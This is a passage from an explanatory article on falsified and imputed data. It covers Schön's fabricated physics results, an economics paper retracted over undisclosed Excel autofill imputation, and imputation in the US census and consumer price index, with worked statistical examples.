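| 60 | 27.2 | | 27.5 | |
| 70 | 29.8 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 2.1 |
| 80 | 32.8 | 3.0 | 32.9 | 3.3 |
| 90 | 36.2 | 3.4 | 35.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 3.8 | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| 110 | 44.2 | 4.2 | 44.1 | 3.8 |

The two resistance columns never differ by more than 0.3 ohms, so a reader could hardly tell them apart on a printed graph with a scale from 0 to 50. The changes between rows are much easier to distinguish. In the calculated column each change is exactly 0.4 larger than the last, while in the recorded column the changes vary irregularly, because subtracting neighbouring readings removes most of the trend and leaves the noise.

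The calculated column also contains much less information. All six values follow from putting 20 and 0.002 into the equation, so anyone with those numbers can calculate a seventh, such as 48.8 at 120 K, without taking a measurement. A measured value at 120 K could be 48.6, which would support the equation, or 55, which would count against it, but a value calculated from the equation can't be evidence either way.

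A similar problem arose in an unpublished but widely read manuscript in which Schön reported how strong a field his insulating layers withstood before failing. The results fitted a bell curve very closely, although physicists expected a distribution of another shape. Physics Today reports that so close a fit would have required 5,000 measurements. Smaller samples typically scatter more around the curve. If a fifth of all layers should fail within a certain range of field strengths, then out of 100 layers, the number in that range would typically miss the expected 20 by about 4, or 20%. Out of 5,000, it would typically miss the expected 1,000 by about 28, or less than 3%. Each measurement destroys the piece of insulator tested, so a sample that large would have required thousands of pieces.

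Investigators have since used the same reasoning in other fields. *Fake-Data Colada* (Leif and Uri, 2014) examined a psychology paper that critics had flagged because its results were too linear, and in which a university committee had found misconduct. Even if the true averages of three groups are evenly spaced, the sample averages will deviate from even spacing because each has its own random error. If the groups have equal standard errors, the middle sample average will fall within a tenth of a standard error of the midpoint between the other two only about 6.5% of the time. The chance of this happening in all of five independent experiments is about one in a million.

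Legitimate smoothing also removes noise, so investigators should ask how an unusually regular curve was produced before alleging fabrication. Someone can also defeat the test on slopes by adding random numbers to a calculated curve.

### Results that contradict known physics

The molecular-layer transistors seemed to switch off too easily. In any field-effect transistor, the gate creates an energy barrier that charges must cross. Heat gives some charges enough energy to cross anyway, and the fraction that can do so falls exponentially as the barrier rises. A gate voltage V raises the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron, so at best the current is proportional to

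exp(−qV / kT),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature. To cut the current by a factor of 10, the gate voltage must therefore change by at least

V = (kT/q) × ln 10 = 0.0259 × 2.303 ≈ 0.060 volts

at room temperature. Cutting it by a factor of 1,000 takes at least 0.18 volts. According to MRS Bulletin, Schön's transistors needed far less than this minimum.

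The reported dimensions of Schön's devices made the result even less plausible. In a standard transistor, the channel, which carries the current, is about ten times as long as the insulator is thick, so the gate has firm control over the channel. In Schön's devices, the insulator was more than ten times as thick as the channel was long. The gate should therefore have had weak control and needed more voltage than usual.

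A measurement that breaks a known limit is weaker evidence of misconduct than a duplicated curve, because it may come from a faulty instrument or, very occasionally, from a real discovery. Beasley said during the inquiry that the committee would have to separate ordinary scientific criticism from claims of misconduct. In this case the committee found falsification, and the innocent explanations were hard to believe. One of the papers that reported these transistors also contained two nearly identical curves for different molecules, with the same noise and vertical scales that differed by a factor of two.

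### The missing raw data

The committee asked Schön for his raw data, the unprocessed files from his instruments. He had deleted virtually all of them, reportedly because his old computer lacked memory, and he had not kept systematic laboratory records. No working devices remained, because they had been damaged during measurement or in transit, or he had thrown them away. The machine in Konstanz no longer made insulating layers of the reported quality.

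Raw data could have confirmed or refuted several of the allegations. If Schön had attached the wrong file to a paper, the right file would have shown a separate experiment with its own noise. If he had measured the carbon-60 transitions, as he maintained, the readings would have shown how sharp they were and how often he saw them. Instead, the committee had to work from processed numbers that survived in electronic drafts and presentations. These were enough to prove that curves matched each other or followed an equation, but not to show what, if anything, Schön had measured.

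Beasley and colleagues therefore concluded that nobody could directly confirm or refute the physical claims. They left that question to other laboratories, which could try to reproduce the results. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and IBM later tried similar experiments but did not get similar results.

After the inquiry, Bell Labs required its researchers to archive their computer files and to cross out old entries instead of overwriting them. These records also protect honest researchers, because they preserve evidence that a mistake was unintentional.

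### Schön's defence and the committee's findings

The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations. It found six others troubling but saw no compelling evidence of misconduct in them, and the remaining two had no clear relationship to publications. Bell Labs dismissed Schön as soon as it released the report in September 2002.

When Schön had used a whole data set for the wrong material, he said it could have been an honest mistake. The committee replied that such mistakes had recurred too often, and that at a minimum he had shown reckless disregard for data. He often admitted reusing parts of curves or plotting mathematical functions, but said he had done so to give a more convincing picture of behaviour he had really observed. In the carbon-60 paper he had replaced the readings above the superconducting transition with a calculated curve, and he told the committee, "I felt that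 a smoother curve would look much better."

In his written response to the report, Schön apologised for mistakes, denied wanting to mislead anyone, and insisted that he had seen the effects, including superconductivity. He conceded that he could not prove this to the committee.

Beasley and colleagues called these practices "completely unacceptable" and found them to be misconduct without deciding whether the effects existed. That was the right response to Schön's defence, since a correct conclusion does not excuse invented data. The noise he removed would also have helped readers judge how good the evidence was. His credibility suffered further because, with one exception, he volunteered nothing about questionable data until the committee confronted him with documents.

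*Science* withdrew eight of his papers that October. In December the American Physical Society's *Questioned papers in Physical Review journals retracted* (2002) announced six more retractions. Four of these papers had not been part of the committee's inquiry. All his coauthors agreed to retract those four, but Schön did not. The University of Konstanz revoked his doctorate in 2004, and German courts eventually upheld the decision.

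### The responsibility of the co-authors

Schön had made almost all the devices, measurements and graphs alone, and no co-author or colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. Donald Monroe, a member of the committee, found this hard to reconcile with the importance of the results. In a 2003 talk covered by MIT News, he said that any other scientist who saw such things "would have pulled in the janitor to come see".

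The committee cleared all 20 co-authors of misconduct. It found no accepted standard for judging whether they had done enough to check the work, so it adopted its own working principles. Under these principles, co-authors endorse a paper by signing it, but they are not each responsible for the whole paper. The extent of their responsibility depends on their expertise, seniority and part in the work. Dividing responsibility in some such way is necessary because a co-author like Kloc, who sent crystals to groups around the world, could not be present for every group's measurements.

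The co-authors had mostly met their responsibilities under these principles. The committee left open only the case of Bertram Batlogg, the senior physicist who had brought Schön's work to wide attention. Batlogg had acted properly once colleagues raised explicit concerns, but the committee asked whether such extraordinary results should have led him to demand exceptional checks earlier. Other physicists wondered why he had never gone to Konstanz to watch Schön work. Batlogg answered that he had asked for more data and experimental details at the time, and accepted that this had not been enough.

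The committee's principles seem fair to specialists like Kloc, but if only one author handles the data and the others are responsible only for a crystal or a theory, nobody independent is responsible for the measurements. Journal referees did not take on that responsibility. Donald Levy, the editor of the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, told Physics Today that referees have to assume good faith. The American Physical Society later adopted new guidelines on collaboration in response to the case.

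### Calculated curves in published graphs

Physicists routinely publish calculated curves. A common graph shows readings as dots and a theory as a line through them, with a caption that explains which is which. Schön could have published his smooth carbon-60 curve this way if he had marked where the calculated part began, given the equation, and said how he chose its constants. Readers would then have seen that the graph contained no readings above the transition, and could have asked for them.

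An author may therefore include a model's output in a graph if they label it as such, but presenting it as an observation is falsification, however accurate the model is.

Schön falsified the curve if he took real readings and replaced them, as he said he did. If he never took any, he fabricated it. MRS Bulletin reports that the committee cited fabrication for the carbon-60 curves with the suspiciously straight slopes. Outsiders cannot check his account because the raw data are gone, but both acts are misconduct.

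Besides labelling a curve as data, a paper must correctly state what was measured. Some of the curves Schön reused may have begun as genuine measurements, but they became false when he presented them as results for another material. A benchmark score is false in the same way when a company measures it on one AI model and reports it for another.

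## An economics paper that filled its gaps with Excel autofill

*Green innovations and patents in OECD countries* (Heshmati and Tsionas, 2023) examined how research spending, patents and productivity affected one another in 27 countries. Almas Heshmati was a professor of economics at Jönköping University in Sweden. Mike Tsionas, who died soon after the paper appeared, was a professor of economics at Lancaster University in England. The *Journal of Cleaner Production* published the paper in July 2023 and retracted it in May 2024. Heshmati had filled nearly 2,000 gaps in the data, most of them with Excel's autofill function, and the paper did not mention this.

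Schön said he had replaced real readings with a smoother curve, whereas Heshmati filled empty cells and could explain what he had put in them. If the paper had described the procedure, it would have been statistically weak but probably nothing worse.

### A panel without gaps

A panel is data on the same countries, firms or people over several years, and it is balanced if each of them has a value for every year. Heshmati and Tsionas wrote in their abstract that they used "balanced panel data" for 1990 to 2018. A balanced panel of 27 countries over those 29 years would have 783 values for each variable, and a table in the paper reported 783 observations for each of 25 variables.

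According to Retraction Watch's *No data?*, a doctoral student working with the same data read this and was "dumbstruck for a week". He knew that some countries had no values for some variables. He emailed Heshmati, who explained the procedure, held a video call with him and shared the spreadsheet. The student promised not to pass the file on, but broke the promise after he saw how much of it Heshmati had filled in.

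The economist Gary Smith of Pomona College reviewed the spreadsheet. His paper *How (not) to deal with missing data* reports that 13% of the values for the study's 19 variables were missing. An index of intellectual property rights had values only every four to six years, so 79% of its cells were empty. Government spending on higher education was missing 34% of its values. These two variables account for about 880 of the gaps. Data on the value of Italy's stock market existed only from 1999 to 2008, and Heshmati filled in the nine years before and the ten years after.

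Gaps like these are a problem for this kind of study because the usual way to fit a model is to drop every row (one country in one year) that is missing any of the variables. If the property rights index is in the model, at most about 164 of the 783 rows can be complete. Heshmati's model also used values from earlier years to explain later ones, so a gap in one year affects the next year too. He told Retraction Watch that without imputation "such data is almost useless", which is a fair argument against deleting every incomplete row. But he could have left out the index, shortened the period, dropped the countries with the most gaps, or used multiple imputation.

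### What Heshmati put in the empty cells

To use autofill, a user selects cells in a spreadsheet and drags the corner of the selection over adjacent empty cells. If the selected cells contain several numbers, Excel fits a straight line to them and fills the empty cells with values from that line. Heshmati selected two, three or four values beside each gap and dragged up or down.

Some of the lines fell below zero, which is impossible for many of the variables. In those cases Heshmati used the last positive value that Excel had produced. Korea, for example, had no figures for investment in green research from 1990 to 1998. Heshmati extended the figures for 1999, 2000 and 2001 backwards over the nine missing years. The results for 1990 to 1996 were negative, so he replaced them with the estimate for 1997.

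Autofill needs some numbers to start from. Where a country had no data for a variable, Heshmati copied the whole series from another country. Smith found five such cases.

| Variable | Copied from | Copied to | Years already imputed in the copied series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market value | Japan | Iceland | none mentioned |
| Strictness of environmental policy | Greece | Iceland | six years |
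| Strictness of environmental policy | Netherlands | New Zealand | 2013–2018 |
| Municipal waste per person | Belgium | Canada | 1991–1994 and 2018 |
| Research staff | United Kingdom | United States | none mentioned |

New Zealand's policy scores for 2013 to 2018 were therefore imputed values for the Netherlands. One number also changed when it was copied. The British figure for research staff in 1990 was 10.417, but the American cell contained 9.900, and Smith could find no explanation.

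In four of the five cases, the two countries were neighbours in the alphabetical list, which is no reason to expect them to have similar economies. Smith found the fifth case more troubling because Iceland and Japan are not next to each other in the list, and he suspected that Heshmati had chosen Japan to get the results he wanted. He could be right, but Japan may instead have been the nearest country with a full series, since Greece had no stock market data before 2001 and Italy had only ten years of it. Either way, Japan was a poor substitute, because its figures cannot reflect the 2008 collapse of Iceland's banks and the loss of most of the value of Iceland's stock market.

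### Autofill on a four-value series

In the following invented example, a country reports research spending of 6, 10, 9 and 15 for years 5 to 8 and no figures for years 9 to 12. The last three columns show the series after someone uses autofill on the last two, three or four reported values.

| Year | Reported | Filled from two values | Filled from three values | Filled from four values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
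| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 9 | none | 21 | 16.3 | 16.5 |
| 10 | none | 27 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| 11 | none | 33 | 21.3 | 21.7 |
| 12 | none | 39 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Fitted increase per year | 2.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Excel uses the least-squares line, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. For the four reported values, the mean year is 6.5 and the slope of the line is

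(−1.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 + 1.5 × 15) / (1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) = 13 / 5 = 2.6.

The mean value is 10, and year 9 is 2.5 years after the mean year, so the first filled value is 10 + 2.5 × 2.6 = 16.5. Someone who selects only the last two cells extends the jump from 9 to 15 instead, and gets 39 for year 12 and a trend almost twice as steep as in the reported data. Frederik Joelving, the Retraction Watch journalist who investigated the case, tried autofill himself and also found that the number of selected cells greatly affected the estimates.

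Heshmati argued that trend imputation does not change the result. In the last column this is true of the slope, which is still 2.6, but the apparent precision changes a great deal. The standard error of a slope is

√(S / (n − 2) / D),

where n is the number of values, S is the sum of their squared distances from the line and D is the sum of the squared distances of the years from their mean. The four reported values have S = 8.2 and D = 5, which gives a standard error of 0.91. The four filled values lie exactly on the line, so they add nothing to S, but they raise n to 8 and D to 42. The standard error falls to 0.18. With the reported values alone, a slope at least this far from zero would arise by chance about 10% of the time if there were no trend, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. With the filled values counted as observations, the apparent probability is less than 1 in 100,000.

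Smith compares the appeal of imputation with what one of his students did in a survey of 54 classmates. The student counted every answer three times, which lowered the p-value from 0.114 to 0.011.

Replacing negative values also changes the slope. Extending the same four values backwards with autofill gives 3.5 for year 4, 0.9 for year 3, −1.7 for year 2 and −4.3 for year 1. Heshmati's rule changes both negative values to 0.9. A line fitted to years 1 to 8 then rises by 2.0 a year instead of 2.6, because the first three values are now all 0.9.

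Heshmati and Tsionas fitted a much more complicated Bayesian model, so these figures do not show how much their own results changed. But autofill matters for any model of change over time, because each value in an autofilled stretch equals the previous one plus a constant, which makes the past appear to predict the future perfectly.

### Heshmati's explanation

Heshmati explained himself in emails to Joelving in February 2024, and Retraction Watch published the emails as *journalist inquiry* (Joelving and Heshmati, 2024). He wrote that he had filled each country's gaps using trends in that country's data. He did not recall how many values he had imputed. He had not done a sensitivity analysis, but he thought the trends would not change the result except in countries and periods with radical changes. He also said that Tsionas had known how he dealt with the missing data.

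Joelving also asked Heshmati whether he had filled the gaps in any other way. Heshmati said no, but the rest of his answer was about statistical software, so he may have misunderstood the question. Joelving then told him that the spreadsheet contained five series copied from other countries. Two days later Heshmati defended the practice. He wrote that if a country has no data on a variable, one can use a "matched country" or the sample average, and that researchers had previously matched neighbouring countries with similar characteristics. He did not say which characteristics matched Iceland with Japan or New Zealand with the Netherlands.

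He conceded that the procedure "must be acknowledged and explained" and wrote that he had unintentionally left the explanation out of the paper. In his defence, he said he had explained everything to the student and given him the file. He later added that he had highlighted all the imputed cells in yellow, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier to retract paper by economist who failed to disclose data tinkering*.

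The yellow cells are good evidence that Heshmati did not set out to deceive anyone, since a person hiding invented data would be unlikely to mark it and then send it to a stranger. They also show that he had a record of the filled cells when he wrote the paper, so he could have reported how many there were and listed the true number of observations for each variable in the table.

Heshmati first said that he would handle the data the same way if he started again. By late February, he said that he would still use the technique, but would delete the years and countries with the most gaps and compare the results from the full and restricted samples.

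### Bad method or missing disclosure

The economists whom Retraction Watch consulted all criticised the paper, but for different reasons. Søren Johansen of the University of Copenhagen called it cheating because Heshmati had not disclosed that he filled the gaps: "he hasn't written it down". Andrew Harvey of the University of Cambridge considered interpolation bad practice but not dishonest if the author mentions it. He thought copying data between countries sounded much worse.

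Marco Hafner of the research organisation RAND Europe was more tolerant of copying. He said one country's data could fill another's gaps under reasonable assumptions, as long as the paper reported a sensitivity analysis showing how much those assumptions mattered. The student was the most critical and said that so much imputation left the data "entirely fabricated".

Hafner's position seems the most useful because it treats a substitute country as an assumption that others can test. It does not excuse the paper, which gave readers nothing to test. The student's word is too strong for the autofilled values, since anyone who knew which cells Heshmati had selected could recompute them. It fits the copied series somewhat better, because the paper presented real figures for Japan or Belgium as figures for Iceland or Canada, much as Schön had used one material's curve for another.

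Heshmati had used the same filled-in data before, in a 2020 paper in *Empirical Economics* with two colleagues, again without mentioning the gaps. The first author, Esfandiar Maasoumi of Emory University, told Retraction Watch that he had not handled the data and had relied on his co-authors. He vouched for Heshmati's honesty and partly blamed journals that do not give authors enough space to describe their work in full.

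### The retraction

Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Cleaner Production*, decided to withdraw the 2023 paper less than three weeks after the first Retraction Watch article. The notice followed on May 4, 2024, and Retraction Watch's *Journal pulls paper by economist who failed to disclose data tinkering* quotes it. The editors reported that Heshmati had filled many gaps in the data in Excel, using trends from three consecutive values, and had neither explained this in the paper nor tested its effect. They and the authors concluded that "the findings of the paper may be biased".

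This account is milder than the one that emerged from the spreadsheet. It omits the series copied between countries and the replaced negative values. It places most of the gaps in 1990–1992 and 2017–2018, but the property rights index alone had at least about 480 gaps outside those five years. Alexander Magazinov, who investigates suspect papers, asked on the discussion site PubPeer which of the two accounts was more accurate.

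The editors retracted the paper without accusing anyone of misconduct. Journals retract papers when readers can no longer rely on the findings, whether because of honest error or fraud. A finding of misconduct is a judgement about a person, made by a body with the authority to investigate. Retraction Watch's reports on the case mention no such finding against Heshmati.

Stanford's web page *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* describes the case and lists both the 2023 and the 2020 papers as retracted. Whoever compiled the page chose that title, which is not the finding of an inquiry. The page also attributes the phrase "questionable methods" to the journal, but the phrase comes from Retraction Watch's article and does not appear in the notice as quoted there.

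### Undisclosed imputation under Swedish law

In Sweden, a national board called Npof has judged cases of suspected research misconduct since 2020. Swedish law covers the same three acts as the American policy, but requires intent or gross negligence. Intent means the researcher understood what they were doing. Oversights and carelessness do not normally amount to gross negligence.

The board has considered whether undisclosed imputation is fabrication or falsification, which the American definitions leave unclear. Npof's annual report, *Årlig rapport 2024* (2025), summarises a decision about a researcher who replaced missing values with expected ones without disclosing it. The board found that this was falsification, because the researcher had left out information without justification, and judged that the researcher had acted intentionally. It did not find fabrication, because imputation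 was the method the researcher had actually used. Npof's summaries do not name anyone, so this one is useful only as a guide to how the board interprets the law. The decision was under appeal when the report came out.

Researchers who appear before Npof often argue that an error did not affect their conclusions. The board considers this irrelevant to whether they falsified or fabricated something, since neither definition requires a changed result. The administrative court in Uppsala has agreed. The appeal court in Stockholm has disagreed in at least two cases and cleared the researchers, so the question is not settled. The board's reading is better for undisclosed imputation, because an author who has not run the analysis without the imputed values does not know whether they affected the conclusions.

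### What the paper should have disclosed

Medicine has the most detailed rules on reporting missing data, because patients drop out of trials and regulators have to decide whether a drug works anyway. These rules do not bind economists, but they are a good guide to adequate disclosure.

In *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research*, Sterne, White, Carlin and colleagues (2009) proposed guidelines that have influenced medical journals. Authors should report how many values are missing for each variable and, if possible, why. They should describe how they handled the gaps and what they assumed, such as that the data were missing at random. If they imputed a large share of the data, they should compare the imputed values with the observed ones. Where possible, they should also report the results from complete records alone.

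Sterne and colleagues illustrate the value of that last step with a British study that used patients' records to predict heart disease. After imputation, cholesterol appeared unrelated to the risk, which surprised other researchers. The study's team later explained that cholesterol was clearly related to the risk among patients with complete records, and also in the full data once they improved the imputation. A large difference between the two analyses does not prove that the imputed one is wrong, because patients with complete records may be unusual, but it does need to be explained.

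The *CONSORT 2025 statement* by Hopewell, Chan, Collins and colleagues (2025) is the current checklist for randomised trials. It requires authors to explain how they handled missing data and to report how many participants each group lost, and why. For each main outcome, they must also report how many participants were included in the analysis and how many had available data. Reporting both numbers would have prevented the most misleading line in Heshmati and Tsionas's table, because the entry for the property rights index would have shown 783 values in the analysis and about 164 observed.

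Drug regulators and companies have agreed on further principles through the International Council for Harmonisation. Its 2019 addendum, E9(R1), requires researchers to define exactly what they want to estimate before they choose how to treat missing values. This matters because some gaps should not be filled. A patient who missed an appointment still had a blood pressure that day, but a patient who had died did not, so an imputed value would describe nothing. The addendum also calls for sensitivity analyses that test the assumptions behind the main result, so rerunning the same analysis with slightly different software settings would not be enough.

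The table below applies these rules to the economics paper.

| What readers need to know | What Heshmati and Tsionas could have reported |
|---|---|
| How much was missing | Nearly 2,000 of 14,877 values, with the number for each variable and country, and the five cases where a country had no data at all |
| Why it was missing | The property rights index appears only every four to six years; the reasons for gaps in the other variables, where known |
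| How the authors filled the gaps | The cells selected for each use of autofill, the rule for negative values, and the source of each copied series |
| What they assumed | That a trend over two to four years continues for up to 15 years, and that Iceland's stock market developed like Japan's |
| How much it mattered | Results without the property rights index, without the copied series, with other substitute countries, and for a shorter period with fewer gaps |

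The assumptions look weak when stated explicitly. A straight line is reasonable for a quantity that changes slowly. Smith gives the example of an area's population in 2011, which one can estimate from its trend unless many people moved in or out. For stock returns, he notes, the 2010 and 2012 figures are of very little use in estimating 2011. The market values that Heshmati extended over ten years or more are closer to stock returns, because they depend on share prices.

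Hafner told Retraction Watch that describing the method would have reduced the paper's chances of publication if the reviewers had found the method inappropriate. Maasoumi's complaint about scarce journal pages has some merit for a long technical appendix, but a table like the one above takes half a page. The authors could also have published the spreadsheet online with its yellow cells.

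## Imputed people and prices in United States official statistics

The Census Bureau counts the population of the United States every ten years, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a consumer price index every month. Both agencies fill gaps in their data with estimates and publish the rules they use, whereas the economics paper with the autofilled cells did not mention its estimates. Despite the published rules, Utah took the Census Bureau to the Supreme Court over imputed people, and in December 2025 economists complained that imputed rents had made inflation look too low.

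### Hot-deck imputation in the 2000 census

For the 2000 census, the Census Bureau mailed forms to a national list of addresses. When nobody replied, its staff telephoned or visited up to six times. According to the opinions in *Utah v. Evans* (2002), the Bureau still could not classify about 0.4% of addresses as occupied, vacant or nonexistent. It also did not know how many people lived at about 0.2% of the addresses it had classified as occupied.

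The Bureau filled these gaps by hot-deck imputation, which copies the values of a similar nearby address, called the donor. "Hot" means the donor comes from the current census, while cold-deck imputation uses a donor from an earlier census. Here is an invented street with one unresolved address.

| Address | Type | Source of the count | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | house | form returned by mail | 2 |
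| 14 | house | unresolved | ? |
| 16 | house | form returned by mail | 3 |
| 18 | apartment | visit | 1 |
| 20 | house | visit | 4 |

The donor must be the closest address of the same type that did not return a form by mail. Numbers 12 and 16 returned theirs and number 18 is an apartment, so the Bureau copies the count of 4 people from number 20 to number 14. If number 20 had been vacant, the Bureau would have recorded zero people at number 14. The rule excludes households that replied by mail because a household that did not reply is probably more like others that didn't. In effect, the Bureau assumes that the counts are missing at random among addresses of the same type and neighbourhood that did not reply by mail.

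### How imputation moved a House seat

Imputation added 1,172,144 people to the 2000 census, or 0.42% of the population. It raised North Carolina's count by 0.4% and Utah's by 0.2%. Both sides in the case agreed that this difference gave North Carolina a seat in the House of Representatives that Utah would have won if the Bureau had entered zero for every unresolved address.

Such a small difference can matter because the last seats often go to states with nearly equal claims. Under the method of equal proportions, which federal law prescribes, a state with population P and n seats so far has a claim to another seat of

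P / √(n(n + 1)),

and each seat goes to the state with the largest claim. In the following example, the populations are invented but similar to those of the two states.

| | State A, 12 seats so far | State B, 3 seats so far |
|---|---|---|
| Count without imputation | 8,035,000 | 2,232,000 |
| Claim to the next seat | 643,315 | 644,323 |
| Count with imputation | 8,067,140 (+0.4%) | 2,236,464 (+0.2%) |
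| Claim to the next seat | 645,888 | 645,612 |

Imputation moves the seat from State B to State A. Utah could make this comparison because the Bureau had recorded how many people it imputed in each state.

### The majority's reasons

Utah argued that hot-deck imputation broke a federal law against using "sampling" to apportion House seats, and that it was not the "actual Enumeration" the Constitution requires. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for a majority of five, rejected both arguments.

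To distinguish sampling from imputation, Breyer used the government's example of a librarian who wants to know how many books a library owns. A librarian who counts the books on every tenth shelf and multiplies by ten is sampling. A librarian who tries to count every book, finds empty spaces on the shelves, and estimates how many borrowed books belong there from the thickness of the books nearby is imputing. The first librarian planned from the start to count only part of the collection, chosen to represent the whole, while the second used estimates only to fill particular gaps in the count.

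Breyer added that sampling saves money, while imputation costs a little extra because it comes after the forms and visits. The Bureau had recommended the sampling law in the 1950s and had long interpreted it as allowing imputation. It had told Congress that it planned to impute in 2000 and met no objection.

Breyer read the Constitution's word "actual" as distinguishing the census from the guesswork that had determined the first allocation of seats. The clause also lets Congress decide how to conduct the count. The Bureau had already tried to reach everyone, so its only alternative to imputing was to enter a zero, even where it had reason to think that people lived at the address. The ruling was narrow, covering a case where the Bureau had made every effort to reach each household, the inference affected "a tiny percent of the population", the alternative was far less accurate, and manipulation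 was highly unlikely.

### The dissents

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought that imputation was sampling, because the Bureau had selected some addresses, the donors, and used them to estimate how many people it had missed. She saw no statistical reason to stop calling this sampling when little data is missing. She also pointed out that when imputation would change the allocation of seats, officials could manipulate the outcome by choosing whether to impute. They could do this if they decided after seeing the results, but a rule adopted and announced before the count removes most of the risk.

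Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissented on the constitutional question. He argued that the framers knew how to estimate a population but deliberately required a count, because they feared political manipulation more than inaccuracy. In his view, an address where nobody has counted anyone must therefore be counted as zero, even if an estimate would be closer to the truth. He was most troubled by the unclassified addresses, which the Commerce Department described as ones "for which we know nothing" and which might not exist. He noted that imputation had moved a seat from Indiana to Florida in 1980, and asked how large an estimate would have to be before the majority objected.

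Thomas cited a 1791 letter in which Jefferson sent the results of the first census abroad, with the actual returns in black ink and the conjectured ones in red. Thomas took this as evidence that the founders did not regard conjectures as part of the count. The letter also shows that a report can include both without confusing them.

Justice Antonin Scalia would have dismissed the case without deciding either question, because he thought a court could not give Utah the seat.

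### The 2020 census

The majority had not said how much imputation would be too much, and the 2020 census revived the issue. Several Florida Republicans, including Congressman Byron Donalds, sued in 2025 and 2026 over the Bureau's methods during the pandemic. Their appeal, the University of South Florida College Republicans' *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026), puts "whole-person imputation" at 10.9 million people, or 3.4% of the population, nearly double the number in 2010 or 2000. The Census Bureau's *Examining Operational Quality Metrics* (2021) reports that the Bureau imputed the count for only 0.93% of addresses.

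These figures measure different things. If 10.9 million is nearly double the 2000 figure, that figure must have been more than 5 million, but the hot-deck imputation in *Utah v. Evans* added only 1.2 million. The larger figure covers everyone whose characteristics, such as age and sex, were all imputed, and it evidently includes many people the Bureau had counted but knew nothing else about. Only imputed counts change the size of a state's population. Comparing 3.4% in 2020 with 0.42% in 2000 therefore greatly overstates the increase.

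A three-judge federal court dismissed the suit in July 2026 because the plaintiffs lacked standing and had sued too late. The court also doubted that imputation had hurt Florida. Perry (2026), in *Federal court nixes challenge by Byron Donalds, GOP college groups*, reports that the rate of whole-person imputation was 3.6% in Florida and 3.4% nationally, and that the judges called the effect on Florida's relative count "entirely speculative". Deleting the imputed people would slightly reduce Florida's share of the population. The plaintiffs wanted the government to find and directly contact the people it had missed, which would be hard years later.

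In October 2026 the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* asked the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal. The Supreme Court's docket, *No. 26-205* (2026), listed the case for the justices' conference on November 13 and showed no ruling in late November. Even if the justices take the case, they may not decide how much imputation the Constitution allows, because the questions before them concern standing and deadlines.

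### Home-cell and different-cell imputation of prices

The consumer price index (CPI) measures how the prices that households pay change over time. Staff of the Bureau of Labor Statistics collect prices for the same items in the same places month after month, and some are always missing because, for example, a shop is closed. The Bureau's first choice for filling these gaps is home-cell imputation, which its *Imputation* (2025) defines as using collected prices for the same item in the same area. The second is different-cell imputation, which uses prices for the same item in other areas, or for related items in the same area, according to Apollo's *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025), a chart from an investment firm. If neither is possible, the Bureau carries the last collected price forward.

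Suppose a bag of apples cost $4.00 in one Boston shop in May, and the June price is missing. If other Boston shops raised their apple prices by 3%, home-cell imputation gives $4.12. If nobody collected apple prices in Boston in June, but apples rose by 1% in other cities, different-cell imputation gives $4.04. Carrying the May price forward gives $4.00. Different-cell imputation may be accurate, but it assumes that Boston's apple prices follow prices elsewhere, and it hides local differences.

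In 2025 the Bureau cut back on collecting prices to match its resources. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the Bureau stopped collection in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, in April and in Buffalo, New York, in June. It also suspended an average of about 15% of the sample in the other 72 areas. After these cuts, the Bureau more often had no local price to use in estimating a missing one.

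The table shows different-cell imputation as a share of all imputed prices. The figures up to August 2025 come from Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025), and the later ones from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026).

| Month | Different-cell share of imputed prices |
|---|---|
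| February 2025 | 9% |
| July 2025 | 32% |
| August 2025 | 36% |
| October 2025 | no figure |
| November 2025 | 34% |
| December 2025 | 40% |
| April 2026 | 40% |
| July 2026 | 37% |
| October 2026 | 38% |

The August 2025 share was the highest in data going back to 2019. It has stayed near 40% since December, although the Bureau had described the cuts in collection as temporary.

The Deep Dive's *US Government Cuts Force A Third of CPI Data to Be Based on Estimates* treats the different-cell share of imputed prices as if it were a share of the whole index. If the Bureau seeks 1,000 prices and 100 are missing, a different-cell share of 38% means that 38 prices, or 3.8% of the total, were imputed from different cells. The percentage can also stay the same while the data get worse. If 200 prices were missing, 76 would be imputed from different cells, but the published share would still be 38%.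 To tell these cases apart, readers would need the share of all prices that are imputed, which the Bureau's table doesn't include.

There is little evidence that the cuts have biased the national index. The Bureau recalculated past inflation without Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo, and the 12-month rate changed by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. This suggests that dropping the three cities had little effect, but it does not test the 15% cut elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025) adds that the Bureau has not measured the effect on local indexes or on those for individual goods, which may become more volatile. Local errors could be much larger than the national effect if they cancel out.

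### The missing prices of October 2025

The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, so the Bureau could not collect survey prices for October. On November 21 it cancelled the October CPI release, as New India Abroad (2025) reported. It could still obtain most of the data from other sources, such as gasoline prices. With no October survey prices to use as donors, it could not use home-cell or different-cell imputation for the survey items, so it carried all of their prices forward.

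For most goods and services this caused no lasting error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics carried September prices into October, then compared them with the prices it collected in November, according to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. If a coat cost $100 in September and $101 in November, the index showed no change in October and a 1% rise in November, which is the correct total for the two months.

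Rents are different because the Bureau divides its sample of homes into six panels and surveys each one twice a year. The homes due in October had last been surveyed in April, so the Bureau reused their April rents for October. In November it surveyed another panel and compared those rents with the same panel's rents from May, so it could not recover the increase missed in October.

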